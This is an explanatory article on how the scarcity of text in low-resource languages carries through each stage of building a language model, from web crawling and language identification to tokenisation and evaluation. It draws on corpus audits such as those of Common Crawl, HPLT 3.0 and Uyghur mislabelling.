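# How the scarcity of text in a language carries through each stage of building a language model

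## What is the language-model pipeline, and when does a stage make scarcity worse?

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns to predict text. Developers build one by gathering a very large body of writing, called a corpus, and adjusting the program until it predicts that writing well. Most of the writing comes from the public web, where a few languages dominate. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than 100 have enough text online to influence a modern model much.

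A language-model pipeline is the series of processing steps that turns web pages into a finished model. Each step works on the output of the one before, so a language that starts with little text can lose share along the way, keep the share it had, or gain some. The difference matters because developers can change a processing step more easily than they can find text that nobody has put online.

### The stages in order

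Most developers of large models do not release their training data. Apertus, a pair of models that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025, is an exception. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process, which makes the models a convenient example.

The first stage is collection, which gathers raw pages from the web. Most open projects start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages, and then decide what to leave out. The Apertus team dropped pages from sites whose owners had barred AI crawlers as of January 2025, even if the archive had copied those pages years earlier.

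Raw pages carry no reliable language label, so the next stage is language identification (LID), in which software guesses the language of each page or line and the text is sorted by language. If a language is missing from the software's list, its pages are labelled as another language or discarded. The Apertus team took most of its non-English text, already sorted, from the corpus that *FineWeb2* (2025) describes, which covers 1,811 languages.

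The next stage is cleaning, in which filters remove duplicates, junk, and toxic or private material from the sorted text. This leaves less text, but it should be of higher quality. *FineWeb2* points out that applying the same fixed rules to every language risks filtering some of them wrongly, and its pipeline adjusts the rules to statistics from each language.

A program called a tokeniser uses a fixed vocabulary to split text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. The model takes the resulting sequence of tokens as its input. The Apertus team compared four candidates on 55 languages and adapted an existing tokeniser with a vocabulary of 131,072 entries, partly because it spread the number of tokens more evenly across languages than the others did.

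Pre-training comes next and is the longest and most expensive stage. It uses tokens to train a model that can continue a text. Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. Fine-tuning then trains that model on a far smaller set of chosen examples so that it follows instructions. Apertus's fine-tuning examples covered 149 languages.

These two stages can start from an existing model. To build the next version, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, resumed pre-training from the earlier models, then fine-tuned in several rounds using worked examples, tasks with checkable answers, and preferences between rival answers. The second round of pre-training therefore began with any weakness in a language that the first had left.

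Evaluation, the last stage, scores a model on a set of tests. It doesn't change the model, but it determines whether anyone can see a weakness. The Apertus tests covered 94 languages, an unusually large number. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) indexed the resources available for 8,168 languages in *ABAQUS* and found only 210 languages in any of the nine multilingual test sets they checked.

The number of languages in Apertus falls from 1,811 in pre-training to 149 in fine-tuning and 94 in evaluation. These counts show where languages drop out but not how much that harms their speakers, since a model may still answer passably in a language that its fine-tuning never included.

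### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little usable digital text, labelled data or software, no matter how many people speak it. Labelled data is text that people have annotated for a task, such as sentences paired with their translations.

Researchers use the term "low-resource" more loosely than that. For *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu, Tonja and colleagues (2024) read 150 papers to see what researchers meant by it. Some meant a shortage of data or tools. Others meant a shortage of speakers, experts or devices, political and economic neglect, or a community's lack of say over what researchers build. Massoud and Ahmadi searched the field's main archive and found the label applied to 1,073 languages, with anything from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion.

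The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text it has. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares Dutch, which had about 29 million native speakers, with Somali, which had 18 million. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500, while two large catalogues of language data listed 69 items for Dutch and 2 for Somali. More recently, Zamir and colleagues contrasted Icelandic, which has few speakers but a strong web presence, with Saraiki and Kituba, which have millions of speakers but very little text.

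Across the languages in their index, Massoud and Ahmadi found a rank correlation of 0.46 between number of speakers and resources, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree exactly. Some of the mismatch comes from how researchers label data. The code for Malay covers a group of closely related varieties with about 250 million speakers, but it scores only 24 out of 100 because researchers file most of the group's data under Indonesian.

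The six-class scheme of Joshi and colleagues is the best-known attempt to rank languages by resources. They measured unlabelled text by counting Wikipedia pages and labelled data by counting entries in the two catalogues.

| Class | Their name for it | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Dahalo |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
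| 2 | The Hopefuls | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | The Underdogs | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

Class 0 held 88% of the classified languages. The scheme is still widely used, though it is dated. Wikipedia size is often a poor sign of how much text a language has, as *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues. A Common Crawl count is better if the language labels are right.

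Zamir and colleagues made such a count from the FineWeb2 corpus and set new categories by number of words. They call a language extremely low-resource up to 5 million words, low-resource up to 2 billion, mid-resource up to 100 billion and high-resource above that. The ranking of the old classes mostly still holds. When Massoud and Ahmadi paired languages from different classes, the one in the higher class scored higher in 96.2% of pairs. But the languages in class 0 now vary widely. Their scores range from 0 to 60, and 47.3% have at least one digital resource.

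### The claim that the pipeline magnifies the shortage

Joshi and colleagues remarked that pre-training on unlabelled text only makes the "poor poorer" in class 0, since those languages have almost no such text. *Is Machine Learning Speaking my Language?* (Wali, Chen and colleagues, 2020) made the broader claim that a shortage at the start grows at each later step. The team, which included speakers of eight languages, went through the steps of building a language system to see what problems each speaker would run into.

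They began with four tools that were common at the time. BERT is a language model from Google. Word2Vec and Wikipedia2Vec turn words into lists of numbers that a program can compare, and NLTK is a kit for splitting and analysing text. The table shows how many of these tools supported each language, alongside the size of that language's Wikipedia.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Wikipedia articles | Articles per 1,000 speakers | Tools with support (of 4) |
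|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 75 | 2,227,687 | 29.70 | 4 |
| English | 505 | 6,102,188 | 12.08 | 4 |
| Farsi | 72 | 732,106 | 10.17 | 2 |
| Spanish | 470 | 1,605,891 | 3.42 | 4 |
| Arabic | 315 | 1,048,391 | 3.33 | 4 |
| Urdu | 64 | 155,298 | 2.43 | 2 |
| Chinese | 1,197 | 1,124,594 | 0.94 | 4 |
| Wolof | 10 | 1,393 | 0.14 | 0 |

French had about 200 times as many articles per speaker as Wolof, which is spoken in Senegal and neighbouring countries. Languages that a model covered could also lack tools available in English. Google's multilingual BERT covered seven of the eight languages, but the 24 smaller versions of BERT released in March 2020 for teams with little computing power were all in English.

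Still, article counts are a rough measure. Chinese scores low partly because the government blocks Wikipedia in mainland China. Cebuano, a Philippine language with about 16 million speakers, had more articles than any language except English.

The team then tried to turn the Wikipedia files into plain text with a ready-made script. It produced no errors on more than 5 million English articles, and its error rate was 0.02% on Chinese and 0.13% on Farsi. If each error had spoiled one article, Farsi would have lost fewer than a thousand out of 732,106. The script did not work at all on the Urdu and Wolof files because they came in a different format, so someone would have had to adapt it or write another.

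Many Arabic and Urdu books existed only as scanned images, and the software that converts such images to text ranges from 70% to 98% in accuracy. On Chinese scans it inserted stray spaces and wrong characters, although complete texts were easier to find online in Chinese than in some of the other languages. Wolof writers use several scripts and spelling conventions, so the same surname may appear as Njie or N'Diaye.

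Wali and colleagues documented obstacles stage by stage, but they trained no models and did not measure how much any obstacle worsened a finished model. The gap in Wikipedia articles exists before the pipeline starts, whereas the script and the scans are places where a stage might add to the scarcity. The study does not show whether they add a lot or almost nothing.

### How to test a stage

A stage amplifies scarcity if it widens the existing gap between languages, attenuates scarcity if it narrows that gap, and passes scarcity on if it leaves the gap the same size.

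For collection, identification and cleaning, which all output text, the test is simple arithmetic. Take two languages, A with a lot of text and B with little, and work out the fraction of its text that each one keeps. Then:

gap after the stage = gap before the stage × (fraction A keeps ÷ fraction B keeps)

Suppose language A starts with 1,000 times as much text as language B. If a filter keeps half of A's text and a quarter of B's, it amplifies the gap to 2,000 times. If it keeps half of each, the gap stays at 1,000 times. Over several such stages, the fractions of text kept multiply together.

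A stage can unexpectedly narrow the gap between English and other languages. The Apertus rule about sites that bar AI crawlers removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones, so the ratio of English to multilingual tokens fell by about 4%. This attenuation is slight, and it may not hold for Wolof, because the multilingual figure pools all the other languages and the larger ones weigh most.

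Measuring only the amount of text can hide a widening gap between languages. For much of pre-training, Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept the third of the text that a quality filter ranked highest in 20 high-resource languages. They kept a random third for the remaining languages, which had too little text to filter this way. The stage left the relative gap in volume unchanged but widened the gap in quality, since only the 20 high-resource languages got better text. Comparisons between languages should therefore include only usable text that is really in the language, which is harder to count.

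This arithmetic stops working at the tokeniser, because a tokeniser that cuts Wolof words into more pieces has not produced more Wolof. From there on, the fair test is to compare models that differ in only one stage and see whether the gap between languages is wider in one than in the other. A stage therefore makes scarcity worse only relative to an alternative, such as another tokeniser that developers could have used.

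*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that performance gaps between languages often shrink when researchers equalise how they split and encode text and how much of each language a model sees. This suggests that much of the apparent difficulty of some languages comes from choices made in the pipeline, which is a good reason to consider its stages separately.

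The Apertus team ran one comparison of this type during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the same saved copy of the smaller model separately on different sets of examples. When they removed examples with restrictive licences, accuracy on Global-MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in many languages, fell from 0.529 to 0.500. Everything else was the same, so the change in examples explains the drop. They gave only one score for the whole exam, so we can't tell whether the gap between languages changed.

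Zamir and colleagues did not use this control. They built models for Chichewa, spoken in Malawi, and for Māori that beat strong multilingual models by about 12% on average over 12 tests. To build them, they rewrote the existing text, added machine-translated text, pre-trained further, fine-tuned, and merged the result with a general model. The shortage was clearly repairable in part, but we cannot tell from the overall gain which of these steps repaired it.

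Comparing the gap in text at the start of the pipeline with the gap in accuracy at the end doesn't show whether the pipeline made scarcity worse, because the two are measured on different scales. Suppose language A has 1,000 times as much text as language B, and a model answers 80% of questions correctly in A and 40% in B. The ratio falls from 1,000 to 2, but that doesn't mean the pipeline has made up for most of the missing text. Text can grow without limit, while accuracy stops at 100%, and a model that guesses on a test with four options still scores about 25%. Each extra page also tends to help less than the one before. The ratio also depends on whether we count right answers or mistakes. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly in one language and 80% in another, the ratio of right answers is about 1.1, but the ratio of mistakes is 2.

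The number of large corpora that include a language is only loosely related to how well models perform in it. Massoud and Ahmadi measured a rank correlation of 0.49 for translation and 0.27 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A gap in the amount of text therefore has to be compared with another gap in the amount of text, and a gap in accuracy with another gap on the same test.

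## How much text does each language contribute, and why is it so uneven?

Common Crawl takes a new sample of the web most months. Its February 2026 sample contained 2.1 billion pages (Common Crawl, *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). In the July 2026 sample, 40.6% of pages were in English, 1.35% in Turkish, 0.70% in Persian and 0.65% in Arabic (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*, 2026).

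### Pages and speakers

The table compares each language's share with its number of speakers, including those who learned it as a second language. It covers eight of the 30 languages for which *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives figures based on the March 2026 crawl. The last column assumes a crawl of 2.1 billion pages.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) | Pages per 1,000 speakers |
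|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 | 2,200 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 | 1,400 |
| Japanese | 125 | 5.72 | 960 |
| English | 1,500 | 41.06 | 570 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99 | 95 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 | 37 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049 | 12 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 | 5 |

Tamil and Basque have the same share of pages, although Tamil has more than 100 times as many speakers. Icelandic has over 400 times as many pages per speaker as Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. English ranks only fourth in pages per speaker because so many of its speakers use it as a second language.

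All these counts rely on software to guess the language of each text. Common Crawl uses Compact Language Detector 2, which can recognise 160 languages. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) shows that these do not include Buginese in Indonesia, Chokwe in Angola or Sardinian, so the recorded share of each is zero, however much text exists. Burkert and colleagues add that the program probably undercounts some languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya.

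Small shares also vary from one crawl to another. Basque had 0.031% of pages in September 2025 and 0.049% in March 2026, a rise of 60%, while Icelandic's share fell by about 8%. The Basque web is unlikely to have grown that fast, so most of the change probably comes from which pages the crawler happened to fetch.

In the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026), economist Daniel Gerszon Mahler plots each language's number of speakers against its number of web addresses and finds a similar pattern. English accounts for nearly half of all addresses. Languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have too few addresses for their number of speakers, even when they have hundreds of millions.

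Datasets that people deliberately build and share are even more uneven than crawled web text. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares Common Crawl with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. English has about 60 times as many pages as Arabic in Common Crawl, and nearly 290 times as much dataset volume on Hugging Face. The Hugging Face figure overstates the gap somewhat, because about a third of the volume is in multilingual datasets, some of which contain Arabic.

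### The sizes in HPLT 3.0

Developers train on many crawls pooled together. One of the largest open collections of this kind is HPLT 3.0, built by a group of European universities and their partners. It combines 57 Common Crawl samples from 2014 to 2025 with older pages from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of the web, and has about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 combinations of language and script (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025, *HPLT 3.0*).

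English makes up 55% of the tokens. Spanish has 658 billion, French 584 billion, Finnish 73 billion and Basque 3.2 billion. Based on the speaker numbers from Burkert and colleagues, that is about 13,000 tokens per speaker for Finnish, 4,300 for Basque and 1,200 for Spanish. Basque has more text per speaker than Spanish, but a model learns from the total, which is about 200 times larger for Spanish.

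The English share of HPLT 3.0 partly reflects how the team built the collection. For most languages they removed near-copies of a page across all the crawls, but for English, Russian and Chinese they did so only within each crawl, to save computing time. An English page that stayed online for ten years can therefore count many times, while a Basque page should count once. English had nine pages for each French one in the March 2026 crawl and has 30 documents for each French one in HPLT 3.0, and the uneven removal of copies probably explains part of the difference. The previous version of HPLT was 35% English and the FineWeb collections are 78% English, so such figures depend heavily on the builders' choices.

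### Why so much writing never reaches the open web

Much of the gap already exists on the web before any crawling. For a language to have web pages, its speakers need internet access and a reason to write in that language rather than another. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but 0.010% of Common Crawl's pages, or about 3 pages per 1,000 speakers. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to the Philippine web being mostly in English.

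Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, scored 7,613 languages on two scales. One combined the number of native speakers with how securely parents pass the language on, and the other measured its presence online. 27% of the languages ranked in the top half on the first scale and the bottom half on the second. Their leading example is Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but less presence online than Icelandic. They describe the whole group as having millions of speakers, which can't be right for most of it, because many languages in the top half of the first scale are small.

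Khanna and Li blame colonial rule, since these languages cluster in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and Indigenous regions of the Americas. Ajao (2026), in *Power Asymmetries, Bias, and AI*, explains how this could work. Colonial governments favoured European languages in schools, administration and publishing, which influenced which languages later had a standard written form, archives and digital text. The account is plausible, but many of the same regions also have low incomes and poor internet access today, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributes.

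When few people write online in a language, institutions may supply much of its text. Oepen and colleagues found that biblical websites supplied more than half the documents in up to 25 languages, many of them African. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb2 to state media, along with 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian, but only 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. These figures may partly reflect which sites the crawler reached and which pages the filters kept. Still, a model that learns Uyghur from FineWeb2 gets a large part of its Uyghur text from state media.

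Books and newspapers could make up for some of the missing web text, but someone has to scan them and use optical character recognition to turn the images into text. Wali and colleagues put the accuracy of optical character recognition at 70% to 98%. If those figures refer to single characters and the errors fall at random, a five-letter word comes out right about 90% of the time at the top of the range and 17% of the time at the bottom.

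Even a well-scanned book may not get into a web corpus. Common Crawl collects few files other than ordinary web pages. It also cuts off long files, at about 1 megabyte until March 2025 and about 5 megabytes since then, and a scanned book can easily be larger.

When a language has several scripts or spellings, its text is divided among them, so a model sees less text in any one form. Hausa, a major language of Nigeria and Niger, has both a Latin and an Arabic script. Many Yoruba datasets leave out tone marks, as Ajao points out, so the words for "hand" and "money" can look the same. Burkert and colleagues left Kurdish out of their test because it has two written standards and two scripts.

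A lot of language use leaves no public text. Khanna and Li point to communities with strong oral traditions, whose stories and knowledge nobody has recorded in digital form. Crawlers also can't reach private messages. Languages with plenty of web text have gaps too. Persian has a cleaned corpus of 72.9 billion tokens, yet Mortazavi and colleagues note that private conversation, regional usage, contracts and clinical notes remain scarce in Persian corpora.

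Copyright limits the use of text that already exists. A library may scan a recent novel but have no right to put it online. For *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages*, Antonijević Ubois (July 2026) interviewed ten scholars and language-technology practitioners about Serbian and found four barriers, which were limited corpora, too little digitisation, restrictive copyright and only partial institutional support. Developers then rely on low-quality web data and on multilingual models that reproduce bias.

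Serbian had 0.21% of Common Crawl's pages in September 2025, about seven times Basque's share, so these barriers can affect languages well above the bottom of the ranking. Ten interviews in one country can show that a barrier exists, but not how much text it keeps offline.

Other publishers put their text online but refuse crawlers. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) names Facebook and the *New York Times* among the sites that block Common Crawl from most or all of their pages. English may lose more text to refusals overall than other languages do, as it did in the Apertus data. But a single refusal can take a larger share of a small language's text. If state media barred the crawler, Uyghur could lose more than a sixth of its pages and Chinese hardly any.

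### How a crawler chooses its pages

A crawler starts from a list of addresses, called seeds, and follows the links on each page it fetches to find more pages. Common Crawl has described one crawl for finding new pages that began at the home pages of the top 60 million sites and followed links for at most six steps. The seeds also included 2 to 3 million addresses in 130 less-represented languages. The crawler can't discover a page this way unless a chain of links leads to it from a seed.

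The list is always longer than the crawler can get through, so pages have to be prioritized. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, describe how this works at the Common Crawl Foundation, where they are based. Each month's list comes from the database of earlier crawls, ranked by a score called harmonic centrality. A site's score is the sum of 1 divided by the number of links on the shortest path to it from each other site. A site that many others can reach in a few clicks therefore scores high. The foundation also sets a page budget for each host (roughly, each separately named site).

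Paris and colleagues model the web as a core of well-linked pages, which the crawler fetches every time, and a surrounding shell, which it fetches only in part. If the core is a fraction κ of all pages and the crawler fetches a fraction c of the shell, then

fraction of all pages fetched = κ + (1 − κ) × c

Under this formula, crawling could widen the gap between two languages. As an invented example, suppose the crawler fetches all of the core and a fifth of the shell, and that the core holds 30% of the pages in language A but only 5% of those in language B. The crawler then gets 44% of A's pages and 24% of B's, so the ratio of A's pages to B's is 1.8 times higher in the crawl than on the web. Paris and colleagues fitted their model to whole archives rather than to single languages, so we can't use it to work out how large the core is for Tamil or Kinyarwanda.

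The Mozilla Foundation also argues, without giving numbers, that favouring sites with many links makes the sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. The crawler's language setting may add to the effect. Common Crawl said in a release note that its crawler was again asking servers for English content, and a site with versions in several languages may respond with the English one.

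The crawler limits how many pages it takes from each site so as not to overload the server. According to Common Crawl's statistics page on Hugging Face, highly ranked sites tend to be underrepresented as a result. If the largest sites are mostly in English, this narrows the gap between English and other languages.

Common Crawl is also trying to improve its coverage by asking speakers of languages other than English for web addresses where its crawler can start. Between October 2024 and September 2025, 67 people helped it add more than 4,700 addresses in these languages. The Qatar Computing Research Institute separately gave it 30,000 sites from the Arabic-speaking world.

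### How much the crawl itself adds

To tell whether crawling widens the gap, we would need to know how much text each language has on the web. Nobody has a reliable count, and the available estimates disagree. W3Techs, a company that surveys web technology, estimates the share of websites in each language. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism*, from an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates the share of pages and counts each language version of a multilingual site. The table shows the number of English sites or pages for each one in another language. OBDILCI's figures are from April 2026, and the others are from July 2026.

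| Language | W3Techs (sites) | OBDILCI (pages) | Common Crawl (pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 31 | 18 | 30 |
| Persian | 55 | 23 | 58 |
| Arabic | 83 | 5.5 | 62 |

If W3Techs is right, the crawl leaves the gap with English in pages per speaker almost unchanged for Turkish and Persian, and narrows it for Arabic. If OBDILCI is right, the crawl widens the gap 1.7 times for Turkish, 2.5 times for Persian and 11 times for Arabic. In that case, crawling would account for most of the gap between English and Arabic.

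Both baselines have problems. OBDILCI's *Main Project* raises the suspicion that W3Techs counts each site under a single language, choosing English whenever a multilingual site offers it. That would make the web look more English than it is and hide any imbalance the crawler adds. But OBDILCI is criticising a rival method, and some of its own figures are estimates rather than counts.

OBDILCI's figures give some support to the idea that favouring prominent sites reduces the share of certain languages. Hindi accounts for an estimated 3.8% of pages on the whole web but 0.75% on the million most visited sites, and Arabic drops from 3.7% to 1.6%. English hardly changes, at 20% and 22%. A crawler that favoured the same sites would lose much of the Hindi and Arabic. However, the most visited sites are not always the most linked, and OBDILCI says that the lists of popular sites lean towards European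 languages.

There is therefore good evidence of how crawling could add to the shortage, but only poor evidence of how much it does. There is even less evidence for the smallest languages. W3Techs covers only 40 languages, so it can't provide a starting figure for a language like Kinyarwanda.

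## How much text is lost or mislabelled when software guesses its language?

After the crawl, mistakes in language identification can leave some of a small language's text labelled as other languages and put text from other languages into its corpus.

### How a classifier labels a text

Most of these programs work with character n-grams, which are runs of n characters. The word "essay" contains the 2-grams "es", "ss", "sa" and "ay" and the 4-grams "essa" and "ssay". Each language uses some n-grams much more often than others, so the n-grams in a text are a good clue to its language.

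Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *What Language is This?*, trace the method to programs from the 1990s. Those programs counted the n-grams in sample text from each language, estimated how probable a new text would be in each one, and picked the most probable. Builders of large web corpora now mostly use a classifier called fastText. From text with known labels, it learns a list of numbers for every n-gram and a list of weights for every language. It then labels a new text in four steps:

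1. It splits the text into words and n-grams.
2. It averages the lists of numbers that belong to them.
3. It combines this average with each language's weights to give the language a score, s.
4. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, where a language's share is e^s divided by the sum of e^s over all languages.

The language with the largest share becomes the label.

*OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) compares the two fastText classifiers behind the broadest open corpora. The FineWeb2 team used GlotLID, which covers about 2,000 languages, and the HPLT team used OpenLID, which covers about 200. Each classifier divides a total score of 1 among the languages on its list, so a text in any other language still gets a label from the list. To catch such cases, the HPLT team discarded texts whose highest score was below 0.5, and FineWeb2 has a separate minimum for each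 language.

Another weakness comes from how fastText saves memory. As Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze explain in *GlotCC* (2024), it assigns each n-gram to one of a fixed number of slots, a million in GlotLID's case, instead of storing each separately. An n-gram that never occurred in training therefore shares a slot with others that did, so text in an unfamiliar script can get a confident but meaningless label. The team added 157 "undetermined" labels for scripts in which they had no reliable text, training each on random strings of characters from its script. They also added three labels for common kinds of garbled text.

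### Why a rare language fills up with other languages

Three rates describe how well a classifier handles one language. Recall, r, is the fraction of the language's text that gets the right label. The false positive rate, f, is the fraction of all other text that gets this label. Precision is the fraction of the text with this label that is in the language.

Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, showed how a classifier with excellent test scores can still have very low precision on the web. Suppose a crawl has N pages and a fraction x of them are in the target language. The classifier finds N × x × r of those pages. It also puts the target label on N × (1 − x) × f pages in other languages. Precision is the number of correct pages divided by all the pages with the label, and N cancels out:

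precision = xr ÷ (xr + (1 − x)f)

In one example, the web has 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the target language. A classifier with 99% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate finds 9,900 of those pages but also collects 10 million pages in other languages, so just under 0.1% of the collection is in the target language.

The table repeats the calculation with the same classifier for three real languages, using their shares of Common Crawl from March 2026.

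| Language | Share of pages (%) | Right pages collected | Wrong pages collected | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41 | 40.6 billion | 5.9 million | 99.99 |
| Tamil | 0.049 | 48.5 million | 10 million | 83 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003 | 3 million | 10 million | 23 |
| Example language | 0.00001 | 9,900 | 10 million | 0.1 |

The classifier collects about as many wrong pages for Tamil as for the example language. Only the number of correct pages changes, so rarity alone causes the drop in precision. In practice, false positive rates differ between languages. Tamil's is probably below 0.01% because it has its own script, while a language that resembles English will have a higher rate.

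For half the collected pages to be right, f has to be about as small as x. For the example language, that means one mistake in about 10 million pages, and the classifier makes a thousand times more. Ordinary tests don't reveal this because they usually contain similar amounts of text in each language. In a test with equal amounts of 100 languages, x is 1% and the same classifier has a precision of 99%.

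### What ends up under the wrong label

Much of the text mislabelled as a given language comes from a closely related one. Caswell and colleagues point out that Nigerian Pidgin and English can be identical in formal writing, and English is so common that mislabelling even a small share of it as Pidgin swamps the real Pidgin. The same problem occurs in newer corpora such as HPLT 3.0, for which native or fluent speakers checked samples in 23 languages. Oepen and colleagues estimate that 19–31% of its Asturian documents are in another language, often Spanish. The figure is 4–11% for Yoruba and 0–1% for English.

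Language labels are much less accurate for Lombard, which about 3.5 million people speak in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) had a native speaker check 100 of the 1.6 million examples in the Lombard part of HPLT 3.0. Only 12% were usable, and most of the rest were in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese.

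A classifier also mislabels text in a language missing from its list as a related language that is on the list. OpenLID-v2, the version used for HPLT 3.0, was trained on Serbian only in Cyrillic script, but many Serbian speakers write in Latin letters. It labelled their text as Bosnian or Croatian. Oepen and colleagues estimate that 66–75% of the documents labelled Bosnian are in another language, mostly Serbian. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) reports that much of the Shona text in mC4, an earlier web corpus of about 100 languages, was really Kinyarwanda.

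Uyghur is the best-documented case. Its Arabic-based script resembles the one that Kazakh speakers in China use, but most classifiers have learned Kazakh only in Cyrillic, so they can mistake Arabic-script Kazakh for Uyghur. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *MC²*, relabelled the Uyghur text in two open web corpora, OSCAR and CulturaX, according to the websites it came from. In OSCAR, 33% of the supposed Uyghur was Kazakh or Arabic, and removing it cut the Uyghur portion from 220 to 146 megabytes. In CulturaX the figure was 16%. In the 2020 crawl by Caswell and colleagues, most of the supposed Uyghur was Kazakh or Kyrgyz.

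Some of the text under a language's label isn't ordinary writing in any language. In the 2020 crawl, each rare language tended to attract its own kind of junk:

| Supposed language | What much of the text contained | Share of the collected text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dimli (Turkey) | Web page code | 93 |
| Varhadi (India) | Badly converted PDF files | 91 |
| Lambadi (India) | Words with a space between all the letters | 72 |
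| Oromo (Ethiopia) | The English word "essay" | 64 |

The n-gram classifier gave English pages that advertise essays high scores for Oromo because they repeat the word "essay" many times, and "essa" is the fifth most common 4-gram in Oromo.

A unique script does not fully protect a language from mislabelling. Only 16% of the text labelled as Cherokee was Cherokee, because people decorate English with Cherokee characters that look like Latin letters. Divehi, the language of the Maldives, also has its own script, but 99% of the text labelled as Divehi was correct.

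### The 2020 crawl and the audit that followed

Caswell and colleagues at Google found these problems by running a 224-language classifier over about 100 billion web documents. On its test sets the classifier had a median F1 of 96.8, where F1 combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. People who spoke each language, or a closely related one, then judged samples from 17 of the resulting corpora. In the median corpus, 5.5% of the sampled text was in the intended language.

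They tried several remedies. One kept a sentence only if at least 20% of its words were on a list of known words in the language. Another was a larger neural classifier that had also trained on the noisy crawl. The table gives precision before and after each remedy.

| Language | No filter (%) | Word list (%) | Neural classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara | 2 | 86 | 95 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 3 | 83 |
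| Cherokee | 16 | 95 | 47 |
| Oromo | 5 | 78 | 33 |
| Swiss German | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Median of 17 | 5.5 | 52.5 | 71.2 |

The best remedy depended on the cause. A word list easily removed English from the Oromo corpus, but it could not remove Hindi from the Bhojpuri one because the two languages share so many words. The neural classifier was better at separating closely related languages but failed to reject English written in Cherokee letters.

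The neural classifier discarded about 83% of the collected text in the median language. How much of that was real text is unknown, because the team measured the classifier's 98.7% recall on clean test sentences rather than web text.

Public corpora had similar faults. Kreutzer and colleagues had 51 volunteers check about 100 lines from each of 205 corpora in five public collections. In 15 corpora they found no usable text, and in 87 less than half was usable. Wrong labels were only one cause. Several of the collections pair sentences with translations, and many of those pairs didn't match. The team deliberately picked many of the smallest corpora, so 87 out of 205 is not the failure rate for languages in general.

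The audit helps to explain why developers had overlooked the problem. In mC4, 72% of lines were correct when every language counted equally, but 93% were correct when languages were weighted by size. A random sample of the whole collection would have been mostly English, Russian, Spanish and other large languages, where the quality was near perfect.

Bad labels also seem to matter for finished models. Across 21 languages, the rank correlation between corpus size and the quality of a translation model trained on similar data was 0.66. It rose to 0.73 when the team multiplied corpus size by the fraction the audit found usable. With so few languages, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the expected direction.

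### How well current tools do on web text

Tools have improved since then, but until recently almost all the tests used clean text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tests eight classifiers on text from real web pages. More than 80 volunteers, mostly researchers working on their own languages, marked which parts of each page were in a language they knew, producing 373,230 labelled lines in 109 languages.

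The table shows F1 scores for four of the classifiers, averaged over the languages each one covers. The clean text is FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences, and the web text is CommonLID.

| Classifier | F1 on clean text | Languages | F1 on web text | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5 | 204 | 68.6 | 96 |
| fastText (Meta's translation project) | 92.2 | 182 | 72.6 | 74 |
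| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4 | 193 | 68.0 | 76 |
| CLD2 | 87.8 | 105 | 79.3 | 68 |

GlotLID's score drops by 28 points. Its training text came mostly from Wikipedia, news sites and religious texts, and for many small languages almost entirely from the Bible. CLD2, the program Common Crawl uses for its statistics, was trained on web pages, and its score drops by only 9 points. This fits the idea that training on clean text prepares a classifier poorly for the web. But CLD2 recognises far fewer small languages, so its higher score doesn't make it the better tool for them.

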